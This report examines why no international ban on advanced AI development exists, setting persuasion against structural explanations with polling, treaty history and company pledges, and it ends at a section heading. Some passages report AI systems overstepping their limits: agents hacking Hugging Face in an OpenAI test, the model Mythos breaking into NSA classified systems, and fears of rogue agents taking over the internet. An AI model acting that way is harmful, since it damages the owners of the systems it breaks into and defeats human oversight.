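# Political and structural obstacles to an international ban on advanced AI development

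## What a ban would forbid, and two explanations of why there is none

An international ban on advanced AI development would be an agreement among states that no government or company may build AI systems beyond some level of capability. Most current proposals aim at artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. States would adopt such a ban before the technology it forbids exists.

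As of December 2026, no government has accepted a binding international limit on how capable its own or its companies' AI systems may become. The persuasion explanation is that there is no ban mainly because decision-makers do not believe the danger is grave or near. The competing structural explanation is that rivalry between states, the difficulty of checking compliance and the benefits of AI would block a ban even if leaders did believe this.

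### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make them. A model begins as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Developers feed the network an enormous collection of text, images and other data, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights whenever the output misses its target. This computation is called the training run. Its first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model with narrower sets of examples and rewards for good answers.

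Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers let anyone download the file, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The largest known run as of July 2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Analysts measure stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The largest AI data centre in late May 2026 held about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site with around 700,000 H100-equivalents costs about $35 billion and has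 a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

Besides obtaining chips and data, developers have to find out which methods work, which takes more computation than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, of which just under 10 per cent went to the training runs behind released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were about 12 and 23 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and unreleased models. A ban that covered only the final run of each model would therefore leave most of this spending unrestricted. A latecomer who learned from the leaders which methods work could also repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost.

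Companies pay these sums because they expect to sell the results. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Governments have another motive. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the prize in the contest between the United States and China as a strategic advantage that no rival could match. Each side wants that advantage and fears what would happen if the other gained it.

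### What a ban covers, and for how long

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science in the US Department of Energy, distinguishes regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. Governments already regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing within their own borders, and the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Development is the research and large-scale training that produce the next generation of models. A country can police use at home whatever its neighbours do, but it cannot by itself determine which capabilities exist in the world. The kind of ban discussed here would limit development and could leave existing AI products in service, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent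 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Restrictions also differ in how long they last. A permanent ban has no end, a moratorium stops the work for a set time or until some condition holds, and a slowdown lets the work continue at a lower pace. These categories overlap. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, counted as "slowing down" a general loss of speed, a shift of effort from riskier to safer work, and a halt to whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Such a halt would never end for a system that is inherently unsafe.

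The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. It soon had almost 65,000 signatures. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

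Even the statement's signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners had sought in 2023. The text allows both readings because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no date. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would also last until ASI can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

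Governments have so far agreed to much less than a ban. In September 2026, after weeks of public calls for tighter rules, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this understanding will work, and neither it nor the September dialogue limits what anyone may build. During the Shenzhen talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology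 to stay under human control, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The persuasion explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that ASI built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. On the book's website, under the heading *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they answer that nations that understand the threat would not.

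Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so the winner of a race to build one would die with the losers. A government that understood this would want to sign a treaty and would help enforce it, out of fear for its own survival. They cite North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but still has not used them. Leaders bluff and sometimes go to war, they write, but do not set out to destroy themselves.

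Yudkowsky and Soares think many people expect some country to cheat because they picture leaders who see different odds, such as a 95 per cent chance that AI brings its maker great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. They concede that some state might take that gamble, but they dispute the odds. They argue that if building advanced AI is "global suicide", no one who recognises this would be tempted to do it.

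Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect every leader to accept the argument. But they think even a sceptic would hesitate to build ASI if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on nobody building it, and made plain that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives. The treaty would therefore still need monitoring and enforcement, and they accept that enforcement could mean military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. They leave open whether world leaders will come to believe the argument at all.

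In the short post *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace questions the common view that coordination on AI is incredibly hard, asking what the difficulty is in practice. Four of the people who seem unable to escape the race have called AI a huge risk to humanity: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one was on a world-champion team at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. If these four decided together that they wanted a pause, Grace asks, would it really not happen? Could they not persuade the other people they needed, or work out how to verify and police it?

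One of those other people is the leader of China, and Grace lists what the obstacle there might be. Perhaps none of these men has his phone number, or he refuses to talk. Perhaps neither reason nor incentives would move him, or he wants to build AI however dangerous it is to his own country. Perhaps they have nothing he wants. She doesn't say whether any of these is true, but she suspects that these men are not trying very hard.

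Yudkowsky and Soares argue that belief is lacking, whereas Grace argues that people who already say they hold the belief have not seriously tried to act on it.

Grace's post rests on a more general view of coordination, which she set out in 2022. Much coordination is easier than the prisoner's dilemma people tend to imagine, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. For example, she observed that the whole world manages not to eat sand because hardly anyone has a reason to eat it and people know this. Likewise, people would have little reason to build a machine that would probably kill them, provided they knew the danger.

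### The structural explanation

Koonin does not dismiss the risks, but he argues that any attempt to restrain AI development worldwide runs into three constraints that clever treaty design cannot remove. He calls them the verification, self-interest and beneficial applications problems.

Koonin argues that AI development leaves no traces comparable to those of nuclear or biological weapons, which makes a ban harder to verify. Making nuclear weapons takes enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites, seismometers and air samples can help to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore inspect for them, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded its inspectors for a time. Biological weapons are harder to spot, but a company that makes DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government that plans to release a germ may first vaccinate its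 own people. By contrast, a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather. Koonin writes that a determined actor needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". The main methods are in the open literature, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds.

The self-interest problem is that states keep agreements when complying is easy and defect when it is not. Koonin cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which achieved far less than they aimed to because the costs were immediate and fell on identifiable groups, while the benefits were distant and shared with free riders. He expects the problem to be worse with AI. Frontier capability brings advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning, so a state that holds back while an adversary continues loses security as well as income. The temptation to cheat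 would grow as AI became more decisive in war. The burden would also be uneven, because outsiders could observe whether an open democracy complied, while an opaque authoritarian state could in effect choose whether to comply.

Koonin's remaining constraint has more to do with voters than with the military. Nuclear restraint required most countries to forgo a weapon, whereas restraint in AI requires them to forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development, higher crop yields and economic growth. Oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers would object, and Koonin doubts that any government could resist them indefinitely. He grants that many Americans are angry about AI, but says they are angry about how others use it and how much energy it takes, and seldom about whether the United States should stay at the frontier.

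He concludes that governments should try to shape AI development rather than prevent it. He would require companies to document their models' capabilities for a government body, invest in defences, keep the United States in the lead, and seek narrow treaties on issues such as AI-designed biological weapons. The historian Niall Ferguson, also at Hoover, disagrees. Koonin notes that Ferguson's companion paper calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control.

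Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House put more weight on current world politics. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so they see no reason for it to bind the companies by treaty. They say China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Middle powers want access to the technology and no longer want strict rules.

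The institutions that might break this deadlock also look too weak to do so. The United Nations works by consensus, which pulls agreements towards what the least willing members will accept, and it cannot overrule a great power. The United States has withdrawn from several international bodies, including the World Health Organization. Regulators also have far less money than the industry. The researchers compare an industry estimate of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act. They add that countries that cannot agree on what counts as evidence will not agree on how large a risk is, or on whether somebody has broken the rules.

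Wilkinson and colleagues forecast that binding rules may come only after a crisis, once the harm from doing nothing plainly outweighs the burden of coordinating. They cite the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. In both cases, governments acted after the failure, although experts had long understood the danger.

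### Where the two explanations part

Each side grants part of the other's case. Yudkowsky and Soares want inspections and would accept the use of force, neither of which would be needed if convincing leaders were enough. Wilkinson and colleagues write that the costs of failing to govern AI are still poorly understood and that decision-makers treat the subject as peripheral, so they also see belief as part of the problem. The two sides disagree about what would happen once leaders were convinced. For any single part of a ban, the question is which obstacle would remain if the relevant leaders became convinced tomorrow.

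The relevant leaders are first those of the United States and China, then the heads of companies and other states that could build frontier AI. An obstacle supports the persuasion explanation if it would disappear once these leaders were convinced, and the structural explanation if it would remain. Many obstacles would only partly disappear. For example, a frightened government might admit inspectors it would turn away today, but its equally frightened rival might still wonder whether they had seen every building.

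## Whether leaders and publics can be convinced of the danger

Government leaders would need to believe at least four things before accepting a ban: that the danger is grave, that it is near enough to justify giving something up now, that a ban would reduce it, and that their rivals see it the same way. A leader who believes the first two might still refuse to sign because she expects the ban to fail or the other side to cheat. There is plenty of evidence about whether people hold the first two beliefs, most of it from American polls, but much less about the other two.

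### What Americans believe

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Of these, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Democrats were more likely to say "too fast" (76 per cent) than Republicans (54 per cent). In another survey that September, only half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

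The share of Americans who say AI is moving "too fast" is only a rough measure of how many think it is dangerous enough to ban. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that one truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone with that worry could give the same answer as someone who expects human extinction. The poll's questions about priorities are more useful. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

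Other pollsters asked about catastrophe directly, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Public First had asked 2,064 adults, on behalf of Politico, how large the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17 per cent said this was almost certain, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent moderate. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely.

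These figures are compatible, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent may be very concerned about it and still not call it likely. But the gap between 73 and 27 per cent is too wide for either number alone to represent the share of Americans who believe in the danger.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. A ban on ASI mainly addresses the second danger. People who fear the first might reasonably prefer to keep the technology away from criminals and hostile states rather than ban it.

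Many Americans seem to think that very capable AI is near. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49 per cent of respondents expected AI at the level of human experts within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

A large part of the public holds the first two beliefs in some form, but few treat them as urgent. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI as an important issue. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt the Republicans until it happened. If Jain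 is right, opinion about AI could shift quickly, but for now a politician who ignores the subject loses few votes.

Public concern might also split along party lines. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Such a split would matter because a treaty has to outlast the government that signs it.

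### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

Several polls have found public support for pausing or banning advanced AI development. In 2025 just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety (Future of Life Institute, 2025), and 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI (Transformer, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). In 2026, 68 per cent of voters backed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a pause and a ban on superintelligence (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026). In October that year, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised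 its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. In June 2026, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters and made them choose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by a similarly wide margin. The table shows these results alongside the September polls.

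| Poll | Option to stop | Main alternative | For stopping | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Ban more powerful systems until proven safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune, September | AI is "good enough", so pause | Continue, for the benefits | 48% | 31% |
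| Quinnipiac University, September | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down (one of three other options) | 30% | 47% |

The institute found the same pattern when it asked about local data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban them, but 38 per cent did when the alternative included safety rules and help for workers. The institute concludes that people who chose a ban were mostly refusing to leave AI ungoverned.

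That seems right but incomplete. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, which is very close to what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. People tend to agree with survey statements, so the figure is probably too high. Still, most of those who rejected the ban must have accepted this condition. They may see no conflict, because the standards offered in the survey explicitly included preventing AI from evading human control. For a respondent who believes that standards can do this, a ban has drawbacks and no added benefit. Campaigners for a ban think that nobody yet knows how to write such standards, and the survey suggests that they have persuaded fewer people of this than of their other points. The institute recruited its sample from volunteers on web panels and gives a margin of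 error of 4.2 points, but neither explains a gap of 45 points.

Polls also have trouble measuring what people would give up. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac survey supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and 81 per cent ranked safety above staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 per cent chose the reverse. But slower development is no sacrifice to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Koonin's argument that voters would resist a ban is about concrete losses, such as a delayed cancer treatment, so a question about pace cannot test it.

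Support for international control is similarly hard to gauge. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked Americans to rate different ways of governing AI. Respondents thought American dominance in AI was very important and disliked the prospect of Chinese dominance, yet they preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to the other arrangements. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 55 per cent supported coordinating standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it. Neither result shows much about whether Americans would support a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. An experiment that varied the terms of such a treaty, including who inspects and who else has signed, would provide better evidence.

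### Lawmakers who have heard the case

Some campaigners appeal directly to legislators because voters don't negotiate treaties. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence, has done this in several countries. Its founder, Miotti (2026), says in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that more than 150 lawmakers in the United Kingdom and Canada now warn of an extinction-level threat and call for binding limits "up to a ban".

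The number is hard to interpret because Miotti doesn't say how many lawmakers the campaigners approached, how many agreed to a meeting or how many left unconvinced. The two national parliaments together have well over 1,500 members, so the supporters are at most about one in ten. They are also unlikely to be typical, since a legislator who accepts a briefing on extinction is probably more open to the idea than one who declines. The wording "up to a ban" also covers people who would settle for less. ControlAI could test whether briefings change minds by choosing lawmakers at random, briefing half of them, and comparing how the two halves later speak and vote.

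Still, the 150 legislators who signed show that not every politician finds the argument absurd. Miotti concedes that most policymakers don't take the danger seriously, and attributes this to their having heard about AI mainly from executives who promise profits. If that is the obstacle, more briefings should help, and the persuasion explanation gains some support. But a backbencher risks little by signing. Neither parliament can bind the United States or China, and a minister responsible for a budget and an alliance might hear the same briefing and do nothing.

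Whether people believe a warning also depends on who gives it. Some of the best-known warnings come from the heads of AI companies, several of whom called for a slowdown in 2026. In the Public First poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in these leaders. An official who is unsure whether to believe a company's warning may look for experts with less commercial interest in AI.

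### How expert ideas reach governments

Such an official would look for what political scientists call an "epistemic community", a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area and a claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Peter Haas, who edited a 1992 issue of the journal *International Organization* on these communities, wrote that their members share values and beliefs about what causes what, agree on how to test a claim, and want their knowledge used in policy. In his account, they matter most when leaders are uncertain. A minister who does not understand a problem also doesn't know what her own interests are, so she turns to people who claim to know. Those people can then shape what the government thinks it wants, especially once they hold posts inside it.

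Emanuel Adler's article in the same issue traces the closest historical parallel to the case of AI, the spread of the idea of nuclear arms control. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, a group of American strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT, worked out that two enemies could share an interest in making war less likely. Each side would be safer if neither had a reason to strike first. Surprisingly, this meant that missile defences could be dangerous, since a country that felt protected might be more willing to attack. Members of the group advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and argued their case to Soviet scientists at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences.

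The Soviet leadership was slow to accept the case against missile defence. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin rejected it on the ground that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted such defences. Adler's account suggests that adversaries can come to share a belief about a danger, which is the fourth belief that an AI ban requires. It does not prove that the shared belief produced the treaty, because the Soviet Union also had reason to fear losing an expensive race in missile defence, and so had an interest in limiting it.

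AI has the beginnings of such a community. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists, among them Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But AI experts are further from agreement than the arms controllers were. The arms controllers argued about what to do with a weapon whose effects everyone had seen at Hiroshima, while AI experts still dispute whether the systems in question can be built and whether they would be lethal. Many also work for the companies that a ban would restrain. And the arms controllers took more than a decade to get from their first proposals to the 1972 treaty, which limited weapons but did not abolish them.

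### What leaders said at the UN

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes warnings about advanced AI during the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, from the point of view of the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads. On Monday 21 September, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI. In a farewell speech on Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology, and Presidents Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that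 hosts AI models and data, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

Aguirre calls this a groundswell, and compared with a few years earlier it was one, but it is weaker evidence that leaders want a ban. In Aguirre's account, nobody at the UN that week proposed prohibiting superintelligence. A government can endorse "human control" while building AI as fast as it can. Even Aguirre's own demands, which include a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, address what each country should do within its own jurisdiction.

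The declaration's sponsors, Finland and Norway, also had little to lose from a ban, since neither is home to a frontier AI company. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on ASI, expect other countries to sign once they "understand AI risks better". The UN week fits that expectation for small and middle powers. It provides little evidence about the United States, which publicly refused, or China, and their plan has those two countries sign first.

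### What outsiders can infer about China

Chinese leaders have spoken about the risks of AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In Shenzhen in November 2026 he said the technology should stay under human control. Some of the country's most senior computer scientists went further in the Beijing red lines.

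Actions and other statements point the other way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the Chinese government has retreated from stricter proposals on AI safety, amid discussion in China that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Both attitudes probably exist within the government.

Outsiders can learn little from this about what Xi believes. The Politburo's deliberations are secret, and its members do not leak or write memoirs in the way American officials do. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official documents it can refer to anything from a system that escapes control to a chatbot that criticises the Party. Xi could have given the same speeches whether he feared extinction, feared political unrest or merely wanted to look responsible. American politicians who say that China would never accept a ban are therefore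 guessing, as are campaigners who say that it would.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centres and news of their most advanced internal systems. This would help each judge whether the other was getting close to dangerous AI, and it might build enough trust for inspections later. It would give less direct evidence of whether the other government believes the danger is real. For that, each would have to see the other make a sacrifice that makes sense only if its fear is real, such as halting a training run that would probably have won it the race.

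### Whether a visible accident would convince governments

Many people expect events to settle the debate. They hope that governments which ignore arguments will respond to a "warning shot", an AI accident serious enough to alarm the public and small enough to survive.

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares used the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that a warning shot probably wouldn't lead governments to restrict AI. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, which he thought should have made it easy to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Only a few researchers wanted to do this work, often with public money, and no large industry backed it, yet governments kept funding it. Soares argued that governments that failed in this easier case would also fail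 with AI, where the commercial interests are enormous and the case for catastrophe is more abstract.

He considered two possible reasons for optimism. The first was that AI might need only small, crude interventions from governments, which he found hard to believe. The second was that governments might respond when their advisers are senior enough, and that the advisers worried about pandemics were too young in 2020. He had some sympathy for the second, which is close to what Haas and Adler would predict. But he wrote that anyone who relies on it has to explain why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than they were in 2021.

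Several people who replied to Soares's essay thought he had drawn too much from one case. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also prepared for the Y2K computer bug and track asteroids, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Some of these efforts came before any disaster. One commenter listed conditions that make action more likely, including a danger that could affect the decision-makers themselves, harm that comes at a definite time, existing remedies, and influential advisers. Another pointed out that a government can do badly at an easy task and well at a harder one. A defender of Soares answered that AI would require governments to perform better than any ever has, so past successes are little comfort.

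The list of conditions seems the most useful part of this exchange because it shifts the debate from whether governments are competent to particular accidents. An AI accident might meet the first two conditions. Remedies must also already exist, and people can prepare those in advance, but *Preparing for a warning shot* says almost nobody is working on this.

People also have to recognise a warning shot when they see one. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that events persuade only people who already have a framework for interpreting them. Elmore felt alarm at ChatGPT because of years spent thinking about what such a system would mean. A commenter on the same post quoted the essayist Gwern, who had watched Microsoft's Bing chatbot behave erratically in 2023 and concluded that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".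 By definition nothing terrible happened, so people can disagree about whether they saw a warning or a minor bug. If Elmore and Gwern are right, an accident cannot replace persuasion and may even depend on it to have any effect.

American opinion of AI barely changed in polls after AI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The UN panel cited the episode in its September warning. In March, 55 per cent of Americans had told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the figure was 53 per cent. The share who think AI is moving too fast was 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and 64 per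 cent in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC. That second comparison is rougher because the pollsters asked different questions and Pew let people answer "not sure".

Opinion of AI has worsened over a longer period. The share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in polling by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year. These changes look like a gradual trend on which the hack had no obvious effect. The hack may have changed what people think about losing control of AI, but the questions that were also asked before the summer are about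 pace and everyday harm, so they would not show this. So far, the evidence on public opinion supports Soares's doubts more than the hopes he criticised.

Governments reacted more visibly to a different kind of alarm. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Miotti quotes the head of the National Security Agency, General Joshua Rudd, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. The Trump administration responded with an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. When Anthropic later released a weaker version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using it. The demonstration met most of the conditions on the commenter's list because it threatened the officials' own systems, it happened at a definite moment, and export controls were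 already available. It convinced the administration that AI was dangerous in the hands of foreigners, so the administration's remedy was to keep it under American control.

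## Why convinced leaders may still not act

A person convinced that advanced AI is dangerous can say so immediately, but binding a state to a treaty takes far longer. In the United States, a president has to negotiate the treaty, two thirds of the senators present have to approve it, Congress usually has to pass laws that apply it to companies, and later presidents have to keep to it. Anyone who stands to lose from the treaty can fight it at each stage. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies said publicly that development should slow down. The next three months are the best test so far of what such people can achieve once convinced.

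### How Amodei changed his mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that someone would always use it. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to stop when AI was so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt.

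By June, Amodei wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He thought stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, but did not want to go further than the evidence supported. In late July, he and more than 1,200 other employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

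On 12 September, three days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. He feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). His two main reasons were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the hack of Hugging Face that summer, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

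Neither reason involves China or enforcement, which were Amodei's objections in January. He became more afraid and then started looking for ways around the obstacles, as the persuasion explanation predicts. But he asked for much less than a ban, and he made most of what he asked for depend on what other companies and governments did.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic's one promise that did not depend on anyone else was to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, endorsed the essay, saying "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but said the details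 needed work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

Evaluators with badges can find out what a company is doing, but they cannot slow it down. None of these promises limits capability or commits a company to holding a model back until a set date. Altman acknowledged that pacing does not mean stopping, and wrote that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". OpenAI had gone a little further in August, when it said it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. For any larger slowdown, Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree on limits with the government's help.

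An agreement between rival AI companies to hold back their products might be illegal, because competition authorities normally treat such agreements as cartels. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would then write the rules for everyone else. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. More evidence of danger would not resolve either objection, since a person can think AI very dangerous and still not want Anthropic and OpenAI to decide who builds it. Rules written by a legislature would better address Gomez's objection.

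Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, doubted the evaluators. She said such auditing remains voluntary and under the companies' control until the companies settle and publish its terms. A company that can withdraw an auditor's access has some influence over what the auditor writes.

### How Washington responded

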